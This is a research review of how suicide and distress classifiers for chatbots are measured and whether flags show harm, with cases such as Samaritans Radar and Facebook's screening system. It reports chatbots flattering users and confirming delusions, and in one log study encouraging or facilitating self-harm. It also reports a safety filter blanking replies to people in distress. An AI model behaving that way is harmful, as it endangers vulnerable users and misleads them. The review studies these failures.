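The classifier therefore missed at least 80 sessions with suicidal or self-harm content, but the chatbot still gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm. In one, Ash calmed the user down without suggesting a service, although it had suggested one a week earlier.

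The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions the judge flagged. But those 800 include 264 sessions the clinicians cleared and 456 they never read. Among the 80 confirmed cases the classifier had missed, the chatbot's failure rate was 3.8%.

A chatbot can recognise distress that a classifier misses when the meaning of a message depends on earlier ones. One user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and colours stood for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis resources, but the classifier didn't react because nothing in those messages explicitly mentioned suicide. A classifier couldn't have learned this code from old tweets, and would have needed the user's earlier explanation.

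### What six cases can show

The audit's first part couldn't find cases that both the judge and the classifier had missed, so the team drew 600 of the 20,000 sessions at random and gave them to clinicians who couldn't see any flags. The clinicians found six cases (1%). The judge had flagged 11 of the 600 sessions, including all six cases. Its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2% (589 of 594), and its positive predictive value 55% (6 of 11).

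The sensitivity figure is very uncertain because it rests on six cases, all of which the judge caught. The 95% range for the true sensitivity is 54% to 100%. The lower limit is 54% because a judge with that sensitivity would catch all six cases 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶), the usual cut-off. A judge that missed three cases in ten would still get a perfect score on this test about 12% of the time. To raise the lower limit to 95%, the judge would have to catch 72 cases without a miss. At one case per 100 sessions, clinicians would have to read about 7,200 sessions to find that many.

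Ash gave crisis resources in all six cases. From this, the paper calculates that the whole system fails in at most 0.5% of conversations, using the rule of three, which holds that if something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, here 3/600. But about 99% of conversations contain no suicidal or self-harm content, so a system that failed in half of the remaining 1% would still fail in only 0.5% of all conversations. The first part of the audit found only three failures in 20,000 sessions, which suggests that Ash does much better than that.

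The random sample tested the judge, an auditing tool, rather than the classifier that protects users. The paper gives no sensitivity for the classifier, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If 1% of sessions are cases, the 20,000 sessions contain about 200. The classifier missed at least 80 of these, so it caught at most 60%. Because the 1% is based on six cases, the true total could plausibly be as high as 430, and the sensitivity could then be about 80%. The classifier's positive predictive value is unknown because clinicians didn't check the 456 sessions it flagged.

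Every session came from someone who had agreed to share data for research. According to the paper, these users may differ from others in how distressed, trusting or engaged they are. People come to Ash for help with their mental health, so cases are probably more common there than on a general chatbot. If only 0.15% of sessions were cases and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

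### A filter tested on invented messages

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from Verily, the health-technology company where most of them work. They used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, with 100 messages each for suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and five other categories. The other half were about health matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. Two clinicians labelled every message as crisis or non-crisis and agreed almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

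The filter is a prompted language model that first detects whether a message shows a crisis and then classifies the type. The first step had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. The messages were fairly easy to classify, because the risk was explicit in about 91% of the crisis messages and the topics in the non-crisis half included nothing like a novelist's question about suicide.

The table shows the filter's results for suicide in the second step alone and in both steps together. The third row is from another test, on 794 messages written by people, from a public NVIDIA collection about suicide and self-harm.

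| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags in the test | Correct flags at a base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, among the 898 messages already flagged as a crisis | 96.7% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 6% |
| Suicide, among all 1,800 messages | 94.4% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 12% |
| Any crisis, in the NVIDIA messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 1% |

All three tests have the same positive predictive value, but at a realistic base rate their values would differ by a factor of about 12. The second row most fairly describes the whole filter on Verily's messages, because the first row leaves out nearly all the routine messages, which the filter screened out in its first step.

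At least ten of the filter's 17 false suicide flags were on messages about another kind of crisis, since only seven non-crisis messages got through the first step. Some of these errors would do little harm, because someone who is being abused, for example, may not mind seeing a crisis line.

The 1% in the last row is probably too pessimistic for a general chatbot, where most messages have nothing to do with suicide. But the drop in specificity from 99.2% to 85.9% shows how much the first step's result depended on easy non-cases. Nelson and colleagues also calculated how their filter would do at low base rates, and concluded that even the best filters would raise many false alarms and that people would have to check the flags.

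Another team's filter had a different balance of sensitivity and specificity on human-written prompts from the same NVIDIA collection. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports 88% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The two teams may have selected different messages, so these figures don't show which filter is better.

### Simulated patients

Nelson's test used single messages, as much of this research does. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found that most studies of how chatbots respond to suicide risk use prompts written by researchers and only one exchange. Longer conversations are also scarce in tests of medical AI. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 73 queries in a set of health benchmarks, or 0.39%, were about suicidal thoughts, and only nine of those came from conversational benchmarks.

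Researchers can get longer conversations by having clinicians play patients. For *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) recruited ten psychologists to play seven types of patient in 25-minute chats with a language model. Three other psychologists then labelled 1,134 user messages from 67 of the chats. They could see everything that came before each message but not the model's reply to it.

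The labels marked current risk rather than topic. A past trauma with no sign of present danger counted as safe, as did a metaphor such as "I'm drowning in work". Farinhas and colleagues argue that general moderation tools confuse topic with current risk because their developers built them to detect sensitive subjects. Such a tool may treat a friend's self-harm, or self-harm from years ago, as a present danger, which is another example of the topic confound. Their best classifier had an AUC of up to 0.98.

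Only 3.7% of the messages, about 42, were unsafe, and about half of those involved self-harm. The psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of all messages, but their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.57, because most messages were clearly safe and easy to agree on. They disagreed more often on the few messages that weren't clearly safe, even though they could read the earlier conversation.

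Language models can also simulate the users, which is cheaper but less convincing. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 such conversations, giving each simulated user a level of suicide risk and a level of openness about it. Clinicians rated the users' way of communicating as only "somewhat realistic", and some found the users repetitive. The openness that clinicians saw matched the intended level in only 36.5% of the ratings.

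Guarded users are the hardest to detect, so a simulation that can't reliably produce them can't test whether a system detects them. The study did find that a language model and clinicians judged the chatbots' safety similarly. The model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77. These figures show that the scoring is consistent, but not that real users would behave like the simulated ones.

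Basing simulations on real text helps only partly. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* used conversations between chatbots and simulated patients whose profiles came from Reddit posts. These profiles reflect real troubles, but only those of people who chose to describe them in public.

### Telling degrees of risk apart

A banner can appear at any sign of suicidal thoughts, but a more intrusive response requires some idea of how serious the danger is. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether OpenAI's moderation tool and several prompted language models could judge this. Their test text came from a forum rather than a chatbot. A psychiatrist sorted 516 public posts from Reddit's SuicideWatch forum into four levels:

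- no clear personal risk (127 posts)
- passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress (54)
- active suicidal thoughts with signs of preparation or urgency (123)
- an attempt or immediate danger (212)

The language models received a prompt with clinical definitions of the levels. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average F1 of 0.56 across the four levels, compared with 0.40 for the moderation tool. The second level was the hardest, with F1 scores ranging from 0.15 for the moderation tool to 0.32 for the best prompted model.

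The tools could get these low scores without overlooking most suicidal people, because rating a post too high also counts as an error. The moderation tool put 21 of the 54 second-level posts in the top level. When the team asked only whether a post belonged in the top two levels or the bottom two, the moderation tool had an F1 of 0.86, slightly above Haiku's 0.84. Both scores are only somewhat higher than the 0.79 a tool would get by putting every post in the top two levels, where 65% of the posts belonged.

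The moderation tool did worse on 405 sentences that a clinician had written, many of which had nothing to do with suicide. Its F1 for the same two-way split was 0.40 to 0.43, below the 0.50 that flagging every sentence would give. The team had set the tool's thresholds by eye on the Reddit posts, so the low scores may be partly due to thresholds that didn't suit the clinician's sentences.

The advantage of the clinical prompt is also uncertain. The same psychiatrist defined the levels, wrote the prompt and labelled all the posts, so a model that follows the prompt will tend to agree with the labels. Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 posts and never differed from him by more than one level, but Krishnan and colleagues say the real test would be for a second clinical team to write its own definitions and labels. They also note that nobody has tested whether the results apply to chatbots.

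*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviewed four studies that compared chatbots' risk ratings with clinical benchmarks, and it also found that the middle levels are hard. The chatbots did adequately at the lowest and highest risk levels but failed at intermediate ones.

### From recognising distress to acting on it

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still give an inadequate reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured both recognition and reply quality in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and approved a list of things a good reply should do. The team ran 25 language models three times on each conversation. A panel of three language models scored the final replies, and at least one of the three was also being tested.

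In about two thirds of the runs, the model met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of those runs, it left out at least one of the resources or safety steps the clinicians had specified. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Most of these replies were incomplete but not useless. In a sample of 200, 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier reply.

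The models' preferences may explain part of the gap. When the team showed a model its failed reply next to one that met the missing criterion, the model could usually tell which one met it but still didn't prefer it. This doesn't show why the model left something out of its original reply.

The benchmark also found that one model's safety filter left the response empty in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter seems to have reacted to agitation and let through calmer messages from people in greater danger, much as a classifier based only on tone would.

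DistressBench is less useful for measuring detection alone. It measures recognition through the model's reply, and clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition in other ways. Every conversation involves suicide or self-harm, so the test can't show how often a model would treat an ordinary user as suicidal. Longer replies also tended to score higher, partly because they have more chances to meet a criterion.

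### Labels from outside the conversation

Classifiers for chatbots seem to be much better at interpreting context than those in the social-media studies. They can use earlier messages and distinguish danger a user is in now from danger a friend was in before. But most of the labels still come from someone reading the text, so they are proxies for how the writer feels. The chatbot tests also include few real cases. The random sample of Ash sessions contained six, all identified from transcripts, while the 2013 Twitter study identified 171 depressed people by questionnaire.

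| Test | Text | Source of the labels | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Simulations*, random sample | 600 real sessions | Clinicians who read the session | 6 |
| Nelson and colleagues | 1,800 messages by language models | Clinicians who read the message | 900 invented |
| Farinhas and colleagues | 1,134 messages by psychologists playing patients | Other psychologists who read the chat | About 42 invented |
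| Krishnan and colleagues | 516 Reddit posts | One psychiatrist who read the post | 389 with some personal risk |
| Rein and colleagues | 718 conversations with user messages by clinicians | Clinicians who wrote the scenario | 718 invented |

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, did have a measurement from outside the conversation, the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. They recruited 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to use a chatbot called Sona. All of them filled in the questionnaire, and 133 (20.5%) reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves.

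A language model also screened each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it detected suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. On a separate set of conversations labelled by clinical experts, it caught all 58 cases of active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 non-cases. Those results exclude ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to classify.

Over 30 days with real users, the questionnaire triggered 234 alerts and the classifier 50. Clinicians reviewed the available conversations of people who had set off either kind of alert and found no active suicidal thoughts that the classifier had missed. The questionnaire most likely triggered more alerts because many people who reported such thoughts on it never told the chatbot about them.

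The two counts don't measure sensitivity, because one person could trigger several alerts and the paper doesn't report how many of the 133 also triggered an alert in conversation. The questionnaire also picks up passing or passive thoughts that may no longer be present. Clinicians followed up on both kinds of alert with a suicide-screening interview, and 30 of the 71 completed screenings found neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt. Participants knew a clinician might call them, which could have made some more guarded with the chatbot.

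Only one of the 71 screenings found someone who was having thoughts of suicide at the time. An alert from the questionnaire had prompted that screening.

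## Can a distress flag show that the chatbot harmed the user?

A correct flag shows that a user is in distress, but not what caused it. Suppose a company's classifier flags people who chat for two hours a day ten times as often as people who chat for ten minutes. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The users arrived distressed. They had lost a job or a partner and wanted to talk about it.
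- The conversations made them feel worse.
- Distressed people use the chatbot more. Someone who can't sleep has more hours to fill, so they write more of the messages in the log.

A chatbot has harmed a user only if it made the user feel worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower wellbeing. The same pattern would appear if unhappy people with few friends were more likely to seek that support.

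### How flags can rise when nobody gets worse

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are distressed. Its classifier flags 20% of the distressed users' conversations and 1% of everyone else's. In week 1, each user has five conversations. In week 2, the company adds a voice feature, which the distressed users like enough to have ten conversations each. By week 3, the chatbot has harmed ten of the distressed users, and those ten have stopped using it.

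| Week | Conversations | Flags | Share flagged | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 145 | 2.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 245 | 4.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 225 | 4.2% | 10 |

Flags rose by 69% when nobody was worse off, then fell after the chatbot had harmed ten people. Counting flagged users instead of flagged conversations wouldn't solve this, because distressed users who have more conversations are more likely to be flagged at least once. If the chance of a flag in each conversation is independent of the others, that probability is 67% with five conversations and 89% with ten. A user who stops writing also produces no flags, whether they got better, switched to another chatbot or ended up in hospital.

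### What OpenAI found in its logs

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined logs, a survey and a randomised trial. To analyse the logs, the researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt for a language model. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. If any of them finds such signs, narrower classifiers check for details, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user "honey". The researchers checked each classifier on only a small set of examples.

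In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected their cue 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The main analysis, of over 3 million conversations, compared randomly selected users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. Heavy users showed every cue more often. Most of them still rarely showed any given cue, but a few showed some cues in more than half of their conversations.

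The team could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 of the 4,076 respondents. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, so the classifiers pick up something that users also report about themselves. But the survey covered how people saw and used ChatGPT, not whether their lives had got worse since they started using it.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. The cues became rarer or stayed about as common for most of them, but became more common for a minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else in those users' lives caused the increase.

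### What the randomised trial added

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the trial. The team recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the study. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice), making nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

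Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The table shows the main coefficients, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A dash means the paper reports no significant effect.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
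| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. If the coefficients are points on the questionnaires' scales, the largest effect of voice on loneliness is about a twentieth of the standard deviation at the start of the study.

The last row shows only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the five-minute minimum. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more socialised less by the end (−0.22). Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, but a breakup during the month could also have led someone to see fewer people and use the chatbot more.

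Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. Voice users spent 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for text users, so the adjustment matches typical voice users with unusually keen text users, and the people being compared are no longer randomly chosen. The many dropouts could also have made the groups less alike. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

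The trial's clearest contribution concerns the gap between voice and text in the logs. Let *Y₁* be how emotional a person's conversations would be with voice, and *Y₀* how emotional they would be with text. The average difference between people who chose voice and people who chose text is then

E[Y₁ − Y₀ | chose voice] + (E[Y₀ | chose voice] − E[Y₀ | chose text])

The part before the plus sign is the effect of voice on the people who chose it. The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed without voice, and random assignment makes it zero on average. When the researchers assigned voice at random, they found no clear evidence that it made users' conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. With only the logs, OpenAI might have attributed the difference to the voice feature.

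### Classifying what happens between user and chatbot

A classifier can also look for harmful interactions instead of distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, did this for 1.5 million randomly sampled Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

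- The chatbot could distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- The user could leave moral judgements to the chatbot.
- The user could leave personal decisions or actions to it, for instance by sending a breakup message it wrote.

The severe form of each risk appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Distortion of reality was the most common severe risk, at about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks were concentrated in personal subjects. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% of those about software development.

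Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of this in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for actions. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, since people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But a system that wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 would report about as many cases of distorted belief even if there were none.

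The validation isn't strict enough to rule this out. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe cases. The screening step also missed just over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. The study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow what happened to a user afterwards.

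In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported harm. They found participants through a support group, referrals from journalists, and a survey for users who felt a chatbot had harmed them. They left out logs without signs of delusion.

A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts". On a sample of 560 messages, its chance-corrected agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.57, close to the raters' agreement with each other (0.61). Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. Two researchers read all 81 messages that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4% of these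 messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%.

In the logs of 19 people, Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of its messages. This is limited evidence that flattery caused harm, because they didn't compare the logs with those of similar users who came to no harm, where flattery may have been just as common. They also warn that their codes describe these 19 people and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from others.

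In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chatbots had influenced these 19 people or only echoed them. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. Users' delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's delusional messages had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users.

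This shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, which is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it. A manic episode, for example, could produce a run of delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied. Labelling errors could also produce this result, because the language model missed about one in five of the users' delusional messages. When the chatbot agreed with a missed message, its reply still revealed the user's belief, so it would help predict the next message even if it hadn't influenced the user.

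Simulations can isolate the chatbot's behaviour by holding the user's distress constant. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran matched conversations in which simulated users expressed the same distress with or without a delusion. The language models recognised distress about equally often in both, but some were much less likely to point the user to help when there was a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely avoided this failure. The study shows what causes a chatbot to respond badly, but it can't show whether those responses harm people, because the users were simulated.

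### Good moods and quiet harms

Anthropic's measure of whether users sound happier by the end of a conversation can't show that they benefited. A user may end a conversation happier because the chatbot agreed that their neighbours are spying on them, then confront the neighbours the next day. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret. In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

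Even real relief may not last, or may be less than the user would have got elsewhere. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned peer, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

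Reliance can also do harm without any sign of distress in the log. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague loses a reason to talk to another person, even though the conversation looks harmless. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% used AI mostly for productivity.

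The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some participants described asking other people for help they would normally have got from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the group resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02).

The effect is modest, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Still, comparing the groups gives better evidence of harm than any number of flags, and a distress classifier would probably have detected little distress in these users' conversations. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show heightened emotional attachment would also miss most of this effect, since people can rely on a chatbot for work without being attached to it.

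### Designs that can support a causal claim

The strongest design is to randomise a change to the product and then ask everyone how they are, including people who have stopped using it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did the first part by randomly varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, and it tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. Varying the strength shows whether stronger relationship-seeking has a larger effect, which comparing two versions can't show.

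Serious harm is rare, so a trial needs many people to detect it. Suppose a new model raises the share of users who have a crisis in a given month from 0.10% to 0.15%. A trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A large chatbot company has enough users for this, but a university study of 1,000 people would be far too small.

Ethics also limits what researchers can randomise. Mehta and colleagues rule out manipulating a chatbot's behaviour to see whether it feeds delusions. It is easier to justify a trial in which a random half of users get a safeguard a month early, if the company expects the safeguard to help. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in.

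When randomising isn't possible, researchers can link chat logs to questionnaires with users' consent. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts, to compare 195 people who scored 10 or more with 571 who scored lower. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of the higher-scoring group's conversations and 3.1% of the lower-scoring group's. A questionnaire given only once can't show whether the symptoms or the conversations came first, so researchers have to repeat it.

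Two recent studies did this over 12 months, using surveys without logs, and neither settles the direction of cause:

- *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. On a one-question measure of emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, the evidence pointed the other way, with people who felt less connected later using chatbots more. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, believes that both effects may be real, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.
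- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again a year later. After the team accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use, heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. People who were still heavy users had lower wellbeing, but the team measured both in the same follow-up survey, so low wellbeing could have led to the use.

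Comparing users with their own earlier state removes the effect of stable differences, such as a lifelong tendency to be lonely, but not of events in between, such as a divorce. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would improve somewhat without it. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) compared 1,283 users of the mental-health chatbot Ash with their own scores from four weeks earlier, dividing them into five groups by number of sessions. If the most frequent users improve most in such a comparison, the sessions may have helped them, or people who were already improving may have kept coming back.

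A distress flag can still help researchers decide whom to study. If harm is concentrated among vulnerable users, a trial of people whom the classifier flagged before the product changed would need far fewer participants. The flags have to predate the change because the new version might affect who writes about their distress and who stops writing.

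## What have users agreed to, and who acts on a flag?

A distress classifier can run on people's words without their agreement or knowledge, whereas researchers who send out a questionnaire or run a trial have to ask people to take part. A flag may only put a helpline number on the screen, or it may lead to a police officer visiting the user's home.

### Four kinds of agreement

| Whose text it is | What they agreed to | What they may not expect |
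|---|---|---|
| People who tweet in public | Anyone can read their posts | A stranger inferring their mental health from them |
| Volunteers who share posts or health records | A study that someone described to them | Little, if the description was good |
| Users of a general chatbot | Terms of service that cover all use | A classifier looking for distress, or staff reading flagged chats |
| Users who opt in to research or alerts | One specific use, such as telling a friend | The scanning that happens whether they opt in or not |

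Most datasets built from self-reports or forum membership belong in the first row. The people in the second row could easily refuse, and many did. A chatbot user who objects to scanning can usually avoid it only by giving up the chatbot.

People who accept that strangers may read their tweets haven't necessarily accepted that a program will sort them by mental state and tell others the result. The usual argument for using public posts is that the people who wrote them have already made them public. This disagreement became acute in Britain in 2014.

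### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched a free web app called Radar on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later. It worked like this:

1. A Twitter user signed up on Radar's website.
2. Radar searched the tweets of everyone that user followed for keywords and phrases that might indicate distress.
3. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried.
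4. If they were, it sent them to advice on how to offer support.

The app never notified the person who had written the tweet. Samaritans (2014) presented it as a second chance to notice a friend's worrying tweet, and cited a study that had found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. That association was found at the level of populations, so it was weak support for emailing someone about one person's tweet.

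Samaritans later listed the main objections to Radar. The app had never notified the people it monitored or asked for their consent. They might censor their tweets, which would make Twitter less useful to people looking for support. Bullies could also sign up, since a subscriber only had to follow someone, and they would then get an email when that person was at their lowest. Some critics said the app made people with mental-health problems feel more vulnerable, according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

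The charity argued that the tweets were public and that it was not legally responsible for the data passing through the app, according to the data-protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs (*Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar*, 2014). The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, rejected both points in a letter to the charity that December. The blog reproduces the letter in full in *ICO* (2015).

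The regulator found that Samaritans had decided how and why Radar used the data, and was therefore responsible for it. Radar also stored Twitter IDs, the flagged tweets and a count of flags for each person. The regulator thought it highly likely that some of the flagged tweets contained information about the writer's health, which the law treated as sensitive. British law at the time made an exception for sensitive information that people had deliberately made public, but the regulator held that an organisation must still use public information fairly and in ways people would reasonably expect. People take an email from Samaritans seriously, so sending one about a tweet changes what the tweet conveys.

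The letter also cited media reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every real one. It didn't explain how the media arrived at 4%, but it questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair to the people it flagged. Samaritans had tested the app on a large number of people, but most of them had some connection to the project.

The regulator concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act". It knew of no complaint that anyone had come to harm during the short time the app ran. Samaritans apologised, deleted the data and closed Radar for good in March 2015.

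A chatbot company can't use even this disputed defence, because its users haven't published their conversations. The company needs another justification for scanning them.

### Facebook's suicide-prevention system

Facebook put its own staff between the classifier and everyone else. It began using machine learning to find suicidal posts in 2017, and in November of that year it started to extend the system beyond the US, as Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, announced. The steps were:

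1. A classifier scored posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts.
2. Those with high scores went to a trained reviewer, as did posts that other users had reported.
3. If the reviewer judged the author to be at risk, Facebook showed the author helplines and suggested contacting a friend.
4. If the danger seemed imminent, Facebook could ask the local authorities to make a "wellness check", which means visiting the person.

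The engineers ran into the topic confound early. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains that they began with keywords, but people also used those words to complain about homework. Ordinary posts were poor counterexamples because most had nothing to do with suicide. According to Card's *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018), the team's breakthrough was to use posts that someone had reported as suicidal but a reviewer had cleared. These posts were on the same subject, so the classifier had to learn what distinguished them from posts that did signal danger.

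Facebook also used the comments under a post. Posts by people in imminent danger tended to attract replies such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent ones drew "Call anytime". Facebook called reports and comments from friends and family its strongest signal. Friends and family don't see a private chatbot conversation, so a company that copied Facebook's method would lack that signal.

These posts report how often the system led to action but not its sensitivity, specificity or share of correct flags. Rosen counted over 100 wellness checks in one month of 2017, and Card counted over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide-screening tool is used in the US*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. That figure may also include cases that users reported,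 which would explain the jump. None of the counts shows how many visits were necessary or how they turned out.

In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's Antigone Davis argued that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the classifier's word weights secret but a poor reason to withhold its error rates, since knowing that, say, 30% of its flags were correct wouldn't help anyone fool it.

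### Why Facebook left out the EU

Facebook did not offer the system in the EU. In VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe*, the lawyer Ashley Winton explained that European law would require explicit consent for any processing used to infer that someone had depression or another medical condition. According to TheJournal.ie, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Facebook's lead regulator in the EU, raised concerns in 2019 and 2020 about the tool's legal basis and its safeguards for sensitive data. The commission suggested that Facebook consult European public-health authorities first.

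In November 2020 the company introduced a reduced version. According to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020), the software could now make posts about suicide less visible in the EU, and remove those it rated very likely to break the rules. It could not send them to human reviewers. An Instagram executive said in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* that regulators might treat a reviewer's decision about whether to send help as a "mental health assessment", which would then fall under the stricter rules for health data.

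The odd result was that a program could hide an EU user's post about suicide, but staff could consider sending help only if another user had reported it. According to Mosseri, in the US from August to October 2020, the software was the first to detect more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services. Without the software, friends would have reported some of these posts later, so we can't conclude that the EU lost 80% of such referrals.

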